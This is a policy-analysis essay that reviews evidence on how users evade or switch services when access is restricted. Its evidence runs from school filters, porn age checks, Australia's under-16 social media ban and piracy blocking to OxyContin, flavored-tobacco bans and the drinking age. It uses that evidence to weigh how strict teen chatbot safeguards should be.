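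Przybylski and Nash's findings do not establish that filters drive teenagers toward violent pornography, because some parents may have installed a filter after finding out what their child was watching. Filters could also have a real benefit that the study missed, if families with the most curious teenagers were the most likely to use them. Przybylski and Nash call for randomized trials for this reason. They also relied on what parents and teenagers told them, without checking whether the filters were on.

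Displacement could help to explain the British result, since a filter on the family's broadband doesn't affect what a 15-year-old sees on a friend's phone. *Parents' Survey* (Chestnut, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recommends that parents turn filters on but warns that children can disable them or use devices without them. The British study gives chatbot companies a reason not to count blocked requests as harm prevented. A filter company could have reported millions of blocked pages in the homes with filters, even though the teenagers there saw as much sexual material as other teenagers.

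### Students who know only a locked system

A strict filter could also harm students by leaving them unprepared for places without one. Between April and July 2009, Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, visited 35 schools to see how well they taught online safety. Its report, *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), says that 13 of the schools used "locked down" systems, in which staff had to unblock almost every site before a student could open it. The report contrasts these with "managed" systems, which block fewer sites and give students more responsibility.

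The locked-down systems kept students safe at school, but Ofsted's inspectors judged that these students were "more vulnerable overall" because they had too few opportunities to learn how to assess and manage risk. Ofsted compares them to a child who always holds a parent's hand when crossing the road, who is safe but may not learn to cross alone. All five schools with outstanding online safety used managed systems instead. In one local authority, teachers taught children to ask who had written a page and whether it was likely to be accurate before relying on it.

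This is the inspectors' professional judgment. They didn't run an experiment or track problems students had at home. The schools with managed systems may also have had better teachers, closer contact with parents or more staff training, any of which could have made their students safer. Ofsted left out schools it had rated inadequate at their last inspection, so the sample offers little evidence about how an open system works in a badly run school. Managed systems still blocked some sites, so the report supports teaching alongside a moderate filter rather than no filter at all.

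If Ofsted was right, though, the break-even calculation needs adjusting, because it treated the harm on the alternative service as fixed. That harm may depend on what users learned before they left. The 15-year-old swimmer, for example, could still use an explanation of what fasting does to her body when she talks to another chatbot. The invented figures used earlier put the harm on the alternative service at 8, which gave a break-even share of 29%. If teenagers who have met only flat refusals don't recognize a dangerous fasting plan when another chatbot offers one, and their harm there is 10, the break-even share falls to 22%. If the stricter service had explained the danger and this reduced the harm elsewhere to 6, the share would rise to 40%.

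### When districts blocked ChatGPT

Some schools have used their filters to block chatbots. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same. *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to "embrace" the technology, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy.

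Officials could have reversed these blocks because the technology seemed more useful or harder to avoid, so the reversals don't prove that the blocks had failed. New York's block also didn't cover students' phones or home computers, where students could still use ChatGPT.

In CDT's 2024 survey, 35% of teachers said their school blocked generative AI for schoolwork, while 70% of high school students had used it, more often for personal purposes than for school. The two figures come from different groups, so they don't show whether students used it less where schools blocked it. *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, which presents a University of Southern California survey from November 2025, reports that teenagers used AI for schoolwork regardless of their school's policy, and that parents underestimated how much. But a written policy is easier to ignore than a technical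 block, so the finding applies only partly to filters.

For a while, schools were becoming more permissive. The share of teachers who said their school generally allowed AI rose from 36% to 46% in a year, according to CDT's next survey (MeriTalk SLG). Then, in September 2026, New York and Los Angeles tightened their rules again. New York's moratorium on AI tools for students affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of its enrollment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). It covers students through eighth grade (ABC News, 2026, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*), so most of them are too young for ChatGPT for Teens.

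The year-long moratorium could provide better evidence than the first round of blocks. The district could survey eighth-graders and ninth-graders about their use of AI at home and on their phones to see whether use outside school grew faster in the grade that lost access. Students in the two grades are close in age, though they usually attend different schools.

It is becoming harder to block AI without blocking other services too. In November 2026, Google announced that schools that block its AI features will also lose Google Search, because AI is now part of the search engine. Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines. Fairfax County in Virginia had already built a browser tool that hides the AI answers. These school districts are responding to an all-or-nothing choice much as teenagers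 might, by looking for another service or a way around the restriction.

### A blocked page and a refused question

A filter usually blocks or allows a website based on its category, with the same result for every student who requests it. A chatbot can respond to the specific question, ask the user for context and give a partial answer. It should therefore protect teenagers with much less over-blocking than the filters in the Kaiser study, and a provider shouldn't expect its strictest setting to block 24% of useful health answers. Filters are a closer comparison if the provider forbids whole topics, because a ban on discussing weight with minors works much like a blocked category.

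A school also has far more control than a chatbot company. It owns the laptops, runs the network and can punish students who break the rules, yet 62% of students got around the filter at least once in a year. Switching to another chatbot takes less effort and carries no risk of punishment. But school filters block games and social media, which students want every day, and interfere with compulsory homework. A teen chatbot that still helps with homework gives its users fewer reasons to leave. The share of teenagers who would switch chatbots after a refusal could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

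Students who get past a school filter mostly reach the ordinary web, where a page about *Jane Eyre* is the same on a phone as on a school laptop. But a teenager whom one chatbot refuses to help may turn to a companion chatbot that encourages her to keep fasting. We can learn little about that difference in harm from school filters, so even an exact count of the students who evade them wouldn't show how strict a chatbot should be.

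## How much use moves elsewhere when websites check ages or ban minors?

Research on school filters relies heavily on what students and parents report about themselves. Studies of age checks on adult websites have better evidence because they use records of which sites people visited on their own devices before and after a restriction. These records cover only adults, and pornography sites differ from chatbots, but they show how much use continues through evasion, how much moves to other sites and how much stops. The best evidence on teenagers comes from Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, though it is weaker on where they went instead.

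### How the US laws created a test

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornographic websites to use a government ID or a comparable method to verify that users are at least 18. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) examined how users responded.

Pornhub responded to the laws by blocking all users, including adults, in 23 of the 25 states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest pornographic video sites, ignored the laws and relied on the difficulty of suing a foreign company. In April 2024, people in Texas therefore couldn't use Pornhub but could still use two very similar sites as before.

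Brown and colleagues used data on about 550,000 US internet users from Comscore, a company that measures online audiences. Its panel members install software that records which sites they visit and for how long. Because the software runs on the device and Comscore knows where each member lives, the data still include visits to Pornhub by members who get around the block. Ordinary traffic figures would place those visitors in another state or country.

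For each of 15 states, Brown and colleagues tracked use from 16 weeks before the restriction to eight weeks after it. Because the laws took effect at different times, they could then subtract the change over the same weeks in states where no restriction had begun. This removes the effects of nationwide events, such as holidays.

### Where 100 hours went

In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was down 54%, but time on XVideos and XNXX had risen. Total time across the more than 200,000 adult sites in the data fell by only 8%, so Pornhub's figures alone would greatly overstate the laws' effect.

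To separate the different responses, Brown and colleagues looked at the 25 most-used sites, which account for about three-quarters of the time spent on adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours per 100 on all 25 sites | Share of time on sites that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied | 50 | – |
| Continued on complying sites by evasion | 30 | 59% |
| Switched to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
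| Stopped | 10 | 21% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Half of the time was never restricted. The right-hand column matters most to a chatbot company because it covers only the use that a restriction reached. Users continued most of that use by evading the restriction, and the rest divided evenly between switching and stopping.

With that even split between stopping and switching, and if evasion leaves harm unchanged, a restriction lowers total harm only when the alternative is less than twice as harmful as the original service. With the invented values used earlier, 3 for the original and 8 for the alternative, 100 hours on a restricted site would produce about 342 units of harm instead of 300. The break-even share for a complete ban drops from 37.5% without evasion to about 15% when 59% evade, because fewer users benefit from the ban and less switching is needed to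 cancel the gain. Brown and colleagues didn't measure harm, so these figures can't show whether the laws themselves did good or damage.

Reassuringly, almost all the switching went to XVideos and XNXX, with no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25. If chatbot users behave the same way, teenagers turned away by one chatbot will more often try Gemini or Meta AI than an unknown companion app. But after Character.AI's ban, developers recruited users on Reddit, which didn't happen with adult sites.

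The shares are less certain than they look in the table. Comscore's data don't show directly when somebody uses a tool to get around a block, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time people still spent on restricted sites as evasion. Some of that time could come from people reading the notice that the site had closed, or from devices assigned to the wrong state. They think such errors are small, because the time didn't shrink as people got used to the law, and the results barely changed when they left out regions that straddle state borders.

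Some of the viewing time counted as having stopped may also have moved to social media. Use of TikTok and Reddit, which both host some adult content, appeared to rise. The estimates are imprecise, but the estimated changes across the three social media services examined add up to less than half of the drop in time spent on adult sites.

The panel isn't typical either. It misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are computers, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. Eight weeks is also a short time to judge a permanent law.

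### Would teenagers respond in the same way?

Comscore doesn't track devices that belong to minors, so Brown and colleagues tried two indirect tests.

One test looked at the youngest adults, assuming that a 17-year-old behaves much like a 20-year-old. Use fell less among people aged 18 to 24 than among those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group evaded the block. The other test compared computers in homes with and without children, since children probably do some of the browsing on a family computer. Use fell more in homes with children. The first result suggests that the laws affect teenagers less than adults, and the second suggests the opposite. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

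The family-computer result is harder to interpret because a teenager who stops visiting adult sites on the family computer may continue on an unmonitored phone, which the data would record as stopping. The young adults are probably a better guide, though they have had more time than a 14-year-old to learn how to get around a block. Total time on adult sites did not fall by more than 15% in any group studied.

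### Why search data can't give these shares

An earlier study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), found shifts in the same direction. It used Google Trends, which tracks how popular a search term is over time, to compare each affected state with a weighted mix of other states. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, while searches for the largest non-complying site were up 48.1% and searches for tools that can get around a block were up 23.6%. Lang and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 estimates made with different methods.

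Google Trends gives relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the published percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the complying site switched to the rival. Suppose the complying site had 1,000 searches a week and lost 510. If the rival also had 1,000, its 48.1% increase would be 481 searches, or 94% of the loss. If the rival had only 300, the same percentage increase would be 144 searches, or 28% of the loss.

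Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. A regular visitor may open a site without searching for it, and someone who searches once for an evasion tool may use it for months. Google Trends locates searches by IP address, so searches made through such a tool can be counted outside the state, which makes evasion look like a drop in use.

The same problem may affect figures from Britain. Access to pornographic sites there fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began, and subscriptions to some evasion tools rose by more than 1,000%, according to *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026). If the access figures count only visits that appear to come from Britain, the true fall was smaller.

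### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The ban doesn't cover messaging services or online games, and under-16s may still view content that doesn't require an account.

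The most recent official figures are in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

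Of the children who had an account before the ban, about 70% still had one three months later. About 19% had no account but still used a restricted platform, and about 6% had not used any in the previous four weeks.

Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, an account listed their age as 16 or over, 18% said an age check had got their age wrong, and 11% had help from a parent. Most of these teenagers had little need to evade the ban or switch platforms, so the ban's weak effect reflects poor enforcement more than displacement. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

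Meta has since counted 1.5 million teenage accounts affected by the ban in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. But one child can have several accounts, or open another after losing one, so the figure isn't the number of teenagers who left.

### The pull of friends who stay

A teenager who has lost an account has a strong reason to get it back if her friends are still on the platform. About three to four months into Australia's ban, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australian teenagers aged 14 to 18. Of those aged 14 and 15, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, whom the ban doesn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27% of those who would have used them were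 complying.

That assumption matters because use rises with age. Among teenagers outside the ban, use rose from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18. If the same trend held at younger ages, about 74% of the younger group would have used the platforms without a ban, and compliance would be only about 14%. Nearly all American teenagers of the same age use these platforms, and a comparison with them gives a higher compliance estimate of 35%.

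In a separate survey of 328 teenagers, Bursztyn and colleagues asked what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. The 14- and 15-year-olds answered 68% on average, but believed that only 30% were complying. They also saw those who complied as less popular. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated from the answers that compliance could sustain itself only at around 15%, and predicted that it would decline.

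Their revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove that friends were the cause, since teenagers could also have learned that the platforms rarely checked. Of those who thought their five closest friends all still used a banned platform, 86% used one themselves, compared with 15% of those who thought none did. But friends tend to have similar habits anyway. Two of the researchers own shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools and may benefit if people conclude that bans alone don't work. They state that the company had no role in the research.

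The official survey's results on social pressure are slightly more hopeful. Over three months, the share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. That is a real change, but it is still far from two-thirds of a teenager's friends having left.

A chatbot's usefulness depends much less on friends than social media's does. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, so she has a strong reason to evade the ban and little reason to switch. If the 15-year-old swimmer leaves ChatGPT for another chatbot, she can ask the same question there and loses little more than her saved conversations. Friends are therefore less likely to push her to evade a chatbot restriction, but also less likely to keep her on the original service.

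### Did the ban help anyone?

Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents, mostly from New South Wales, from before the ban until about three months after it began. They compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike in almost everything except whether the ban applied to them. They found no clear difference in daily use, but the comparison included only 87 participants. The margin of error ran from 92 percentage points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. They designed the study to detect a difference of 45 points, far larger than most policies achieve.

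The simple before-and-after figures look better for the ban. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the ban failed, although newspaper readers could easily conclude that it did.

The ban has shown little sign so far of improving health. In the eSafety Commissioner's survey, sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing were unchanged. About 65% of the children said the ban had made no difference to them, 20% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Teenagers who complied told Bursztyn and colleagues that they felt less pressure to check their phones and had more quality time with family and friends, but were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. These results don't show what a well-enforced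 ban would do, because most children kept their access.

Some activity moved to other services. Daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming from 26.4% to 29%. Pinterest, which the ban doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the ban covers it, so the regulator can't tell how much of this is displacement and how much is ordinary change in what teenagers like. The first survey also took place around the start of the summer holidays and the second during the school term.

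Neither study found a shift to AI. The official survey showed no significant change in how often children used chatbots or companions. Barnes and colleagues found that 23% to 40% of participants, depending on age group, thought they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, while 8% to 12% thought they had spent more. This is only modest reassurance, since few teenagers had lost anything they needed to replace. According to BMJ Group (2026), an editorial published with the study calls for research on movement between platforms.

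The most worrying change was that, among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have begun to hide their use, and some parents may have assumed that the ban was working. In the second case, a child's use goes unmonitored even though her behavior hasn't changed. Parents who hear that ChatGPT now has a teen version could relax in the same way, even if their child uses a different chatbot.

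### Blocking one site or many

In both the US and Australia, much of the use was never restricted in practice. Online piracy is a cleaner test of what wider coverage would change. British courts ordered internet providers to block a single large piracy site in 2012, 19 more in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the three rounds by measuring how heavier users of the blocked sites changed their behavior relative to lighter users and non-users.

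After the single site was blocked, its users moved to other piracy sites or got around the block instead of switching to legal services. After the two larger rounds of blocking, piracy fell and the use of paid streaming services such as Netflix rose. Users could still find unblocked sites, but apparently enough of them decided it was no longer worth the trouble.

A chatbot company that tightens its rules alone is like the courts in 2012. Rules for a whole industry, such as California's, are more like the later rounds of blocking, if regulators also enforce them against small services. But wider blocking worked partly because people had a good legal alternative. For the swimmer, that would be a chatbot that gives her a useful partial answer. If every mainstream chatbot simply refused, only the services that ignored the law would offer an answer.

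### When a tool for one purpose opens everything else

People who evade one restriction can also gain access to other blocked material. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed that the block led many people to get tools to evade it. Most had used Instagram for ordinary things like sharing photos, but the tools also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked Wikipedia pages. Some of these new users went on to read and discuss political topics that the government had long censored. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect.

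They studied censorship, where access to more information is a benefit. Under a child-safety rule, the same mechanism could do harm. A teenager who enters a false age because the teen version won't finish her essay also loses its safeguards on eating disorders and self-harm. If she installs an open-weight model instead, she has a chatbot that may not refuse any request. A strict rule about something many teenagers want every day, like homework help, could therefore make the rules on dangerous topics less effective.

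It is uncertain how often this happens. The people in China lost a service they used daily, without warning, and had no equally good replacement. In Australia, Barnes and colleagues found that only 2% to 3% of under-16s used such tools to reach restricted platforms, probably because so few needed them. In Bursztyn and colleagues' survey the figure was 30%, but it may include methods that teenagers had only seen others use. Brown and colleagues found no rise in the use of a privacy-focused search engine after the US blocks, so people who evade one restriction don't necessarily change their other habits.

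### Harsher content after a crackdown

A restriction may also make the alternative more harmful. In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues analyzed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). Users had adopted altered versions of the restricted tags, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags attracted 15% to 30% more participation and support than posts with the original tags, and were more toxic and more often about self-harm.

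The crackdown could make things worse for a teenager with an eating disorder who follows the community to the new tags. But the study doesn't show that moderation made anyone's posts harsher, because the most committed members may have been the most willing to learn the new tags, while people with a milder interest left. It also can't show how many teenagers never saw this material because the obvious searches no longer worked. Total harm could have fallen even as the remaining community became more extreme.

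Most teenagers talk to chatbots alone, so the closest equivalent is a companion service where users share characters. If a mainstream service removes every character that discusses dieting, including those that encourage recovery, the users who rebuild characters elsewhere may mostly be those who want encouragement to fast.

### What this means for chatbots

Displacement was large where a close substitute was available and the restriction was easy to evade and covered only part of the market. Bans were even harder to sustain when users' friends stayed on the platform. Displacement was smaller in the later rounds of piracy-site blocking, when the blocks covered many sites and users had an attractive legal option.

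Chatbots have close substitutes, and the average teenage user already uses more than one. As long as companies set their own rules, age checks and bans will cover only some chatbots. Age prediction and California's age signal may make evasion harder. Brown and colleagues note that checks on the device could reduce evasion on adult sites but would not stop people from switching to sites that ignore the law. If evasion had been harder, some of the 59% in their study would presumably have switched sites instead, and teenagers could likewise switch to chatbots that remain open to them.

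But a teen chatbot withholds much less than a blocked website. Pornhub's users lost the whole service, while the swimmer loses one answer and can still use ChatGPT for homework, so the share who switched, 21%, can't be taken as a forecast for chatbots. It is most relevant to a company that, like Character.AI, shuts minors out altogether, and least relevant to one that leaves a dangerous detail out of an otherwise useful answer. Partial restrictions can still cause switching. When Pornhub removed only its unverified videos in 2020, some users moved to competitors, according to research by Madio and colleagues that Brown and colleagues cite.

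## What do limits on drugs, tobacco and alcohol show about substitution?

Research on age checks shows how much use moved away from Pornhub but reveals little about whether the move caused harm, because people who left mostly went to similar sites. With drugs, tobacco and alcohol, some alternatives are far more dangerous than others, and death records can show the harm from what people switched to. Economists call this kind of switching *substitution*.

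Harm reduction began as a practical response to drug users who weren't going to stop. In 1926 a British government committee accepted that doctors could prescribe opiates to dependent patients who couldn't manage without them. The modern movement dates from the 1980s. A drug users' group in Amsterdam helped start a needle exchange in 1984 to prevent hepatitis. Once HIV began to spread through shared needles, health workers in Liverpool and other cities set up similar programs. Advocates judge a drug policy by how much harm people suffer, not only by how many use drugs.

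### A painkiller that became harder to misuse

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. People who misused it had found ways to get the full dose at once, which is far more dangerous. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version that was much harder to misuse in this way. The new pill resembled a partial answer from a chatbot because it still helped legitimate users, in this case pain patients, who could take it as before.

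The new pill reached the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, since the change should matter most where misuse had been common. Misuse fell most in those states, by nearly half, and by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014.

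But heroin deaths then rose fastest in the same states. Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths. By 2013, a typical difference between states in earlier misuse (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or 47% of the earlier average. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill could account for up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net change in total overdose deaths.

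*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used monthly data to date the change more precisely. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Seven other government-tracked opioids showed no similar break, so a general crackdown on painkillers probably doesn't explain the change. Heroin deaths rose most steeply in states where both heroin and oxycodone had been most widely used. Evans and colleagues conclude that for every opioid death the reformulated pill prevented, one more person died from heroin.

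This could have happened even if only a minority of users switched. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs. Of those, 70% had moved to heroin, which is about 23% of everyone surveyed. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. The sample was small and not random, so the 23% is only a rough guide. But heroin is so much deadlier than OxyContin that even a little switching could cancel the benefit of a large fall in misuse, which would make the break-even share low.

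The main objection is that heroin use had started to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge a slight increase in heroin deaths from 2007, but that doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010 or why the later rise was concentrated where OxyContin misuse had been common. Their results also held when they left out Florida, which was closing down clinics that prescribed painkillers too freely.

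The finding of no net change is less certain. Opioid deaths had already been growing faster in the states with the most misuse, and Alpert and colleagues call their estimates for these deaths suggestive. Some benefit could have come later, if the new pill kept people from ever starting. But in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), Powell and Pacula found that total overdose deaths eventually grew more in the states most exposed to the change, as the illegal market expanded and moved to fentanyl.

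### Did flavor bans make teenagers smoke?

Most OxyContin users were adults, and many were dependent on the drug. Bans on flavored tobacco are a closer comparison because they are meant mainly to protect teenagers. Nearly nine in ten American students who vape use flavored products, and some might smoke cigarettes if those products were banned.

San Francisco banned the sale of all flavored tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, in 2018. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales* (Friedman, 2021) compared the city's high school students under 18 with those in seven other school districts. Smoking had followed similar trends in San Francisco and the other districts before the ban, but in the 2019 survey 6.2% of San Francisco's students had smoked in the past month, compared with 2.8% elsewhere. After adjustment, the odds that a San Francisco student smoked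 had more than doubled relative to the other districts.

Liu, Hartman and colleagues (2022) replied in *Youth tobacco use before and after flavoured tobacco sales restrictions in Oakland* that the 2019 survey couldn't measure the ban's effect because San Francisco's students had answered it before enforcement began. Enforcement started in January 2019, according to Mass General, the hospital where the senior author works. Liu and colleagues also pointed to neighboring Oakland, where smoking among high school students fell after the city restricted sales of flavored tobacco in convenience stores.

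Cadham, Liber and colleagues (2022) note in *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery systems* that these critics did no formal analysis of their own, and that Friedman still found the association when using the date the law took effect. But that only partly answers the objection. If shops were still selling flavored products when students filled in the survey, few students had a reason to switch, even if the law had taken effect. Friedman also didn't analyze vaping, partly because the survey didn't separate nicotine from marijuana. The study therefore can't show that the additional smokers were former vapers.

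San Francisco is weak evidence for either side, but we now have estimates from many more places. In *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared six states that introduced flavor bans around 2020 with states that had none. Among high school students, smoking in 2021 was 1.8 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in states without bans. By 2023 the gap was 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant, but for young adults it remained at about 3 points. The extra smoking among students was mainly among those who vaped or had vaped before, as we would expect if they were switching to cigarettes or using both.

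The result for Californian teenagers is more encouraging. Giovanni Appolon and colleagues used surveys of 2.8 million students between 2017 and 2022 to compare cities and counties with and without local flavor bans (UC San Diego, 2026). Vaping was 2.4 percentage points lower with a ban, and smoking was essentially unchanged. Glantz (2026), in *Local flavor bans followed by big drops in youth e-cig use*, emphasizes an estimated drop in vaping of 9.3 points after four years and calls it huge. That estimate needs caution because it is larger than the share of students who vaped in places without a ban, which was only 7.7%.

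Whether a ban lowers total harm depends on how dangerous vaping is compared with smoking. A ban that removes five vapers and adds one smoker leaves total harm unchanged if vaping is one-fifth as harmful as smoking. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the published estimates, including those for daily use in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024).

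| Study and group | Change in vaping (points) | Change in smoking (points) | The ban lowers harm only if vaping is at least this harmful relative to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, ages 18–29 | −3.6 | +2.2 | 61% |
| Cheng and colleagues, ages 18–24, 2023 | −6.0* | +3.2 | 53% |
| Cheng and colleagues, high school, 2021 | −1.9* | +1.8 | 95% |
| Cheng and colleagues, high school, 2023 | −2.7* | +0.6* | 22% |
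| Appolon and colleagues, grades 7, 9 and 11 | −2.4 | +0.2* | 8% |

(* Not statistically significant.)

Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, cite two expert estimates of how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. The median estimate in a 2020 survey of 137 tobacco researchers was 25% as harmful. An earlier panel put it at no more than 5%. At 25%, the bans did net harm among young adults, had a net effect close to zero among high school students in 2023, and did net good in California. At 5%, the net effect would be slightly harmful even in California, although the increase in smoking there may be due to chance. The calculation also counts a student who tried one cigarette in the past month as a smoker.

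Cotti and colleagues similarly found that flavor bans reduced frequent vaping among high school students by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points and raised smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by about 2.5 points. Federal law had already banned flavored cigarettes other than menthol, so these young people probably weren't getting their preferred flavor by switching. They apparently preferred an ordinary cigarette to an unflavored e-cigarette.

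The strongest reason to doubt the harm to young adults is that smoking was already falling everywhere. In Cheng and colleagues' data, it fell from 6.7% to 3.8% among young adults in states with bans and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The drop was twice as large in percentage points in states without bans, but the proportional drops were similar, at 43% with bans and 48% without. Cheng and colleagues note that smoking may have had less room to fall in states with bans because they had fewer smokers to begin with. But this doesn't easily explain why the additional smoking among students was mostly in current and former vapers.

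For minors, the evidence is inconclusive. *Comprehensive E-Cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use Among Youth and Adults* (Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues, 2025) also found a shift to cigarettes among young adults. Among teenagers, though, trends already differed between states before the bans, so the comparison is unreliable. *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) followed people who had never vaped. Bans more than halved the share of young adults who started vaping but had no clear effect on adolescents. Shops already weren't allowed to sell to adolescents, and Lin and colleagues note that young people may still get flavored products from friends, online or in another state.

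Researchers on both sides have competing interests. The reply to Friedman has a senior author who is a paid expert witness against tobacco companies, and two of Cotti's co-authors received support from an organization that Philip Morris International used to fund.

How a ban treats the alternatives may matter as much as how strict it is. In 2020 federal regulators restricted flavored cartridges but exempted disposable e-cigarettes, and adolescents quickly moved to disposables. Maryland's ban left menthol e-cigarettes on sale, which gave vapers a legal option other than smoking. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre see Maryland's approach as a possible alternative to stricter bans. Cheng and colleagues are less convinced, because they found that smoking increased among high school students and 18- to 24-year-olds in Maryland too. A chatbot provider faces a similar choice when it decides whether to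 allow partial answers, and the evidence from Maryland suggests that allowing them may help without solving the problem.

### The drinking age

Many young people evade the US minimum drinking age, but it still saves lives. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared Americans just under 21 with those just over, who can buy alcohol legally. At 21, people drank on 21% more days and their death rate rose by 9%, mainly because of car accidents, alcohol-related causes and suicides.

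Carpenter and Dobkin counted deaths from every cause, so their estimate includes any deaths from what people under 21 did instead of drinking. That makes it much stronger evidence than a count of alcohol sales. But it compares 20-year-olds with 21-year-olds, and both may respond differently from 15-year-olds. Some of the deaths at 21 could also come from inexperience, in which case the law partly delays the danger instead of removing it.

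Some young people substituted marijuana for alcohol when drinking was restricted. *Alcohol, Marijuana, and American Youth* (DiNardo and Lemieux, 2001) examined high school seniors in 43 states during the 1980s, when many states raised their drinking age. Slightly fewer students drank, and slightly more used marijuana. *The Effect of Alcohol Availability on Marijuana Use* (Crost and Guerrero, 2012) found that marijuana use drops at 21, when alcohol becomes legal. Alpert and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that young people switch between the two drugs.

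Switching canceled the benefit with OxyContin but not here, probably because marijuana is much less likely than alcohol to kill a young person. Marijuana can still do harm that death rates don't capture, for instance to a student's schoolwork.

### When a delay is enough

Research on suicide prevention gives another reason to restrict something even when alternatives exist. Total suicides often fall when access to one common means is limited, so not everyone switches to another. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew showed in 1988 that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, as a change made for unrelated reasons gradually removed one common means. Suicide was increasing in most other European countries at the time. In *Suicide prevention strategies revisited*, Zalsman, Hawton and colleagues (2016) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that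 the evidence for limiting access had become stronger.

The most likely explanation is that many suicidal crises are short. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said ten minutes or less had passed between the thought of suicide and the attempt. Most people who get through such a crisis don't later die by suicide. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide, many of them decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

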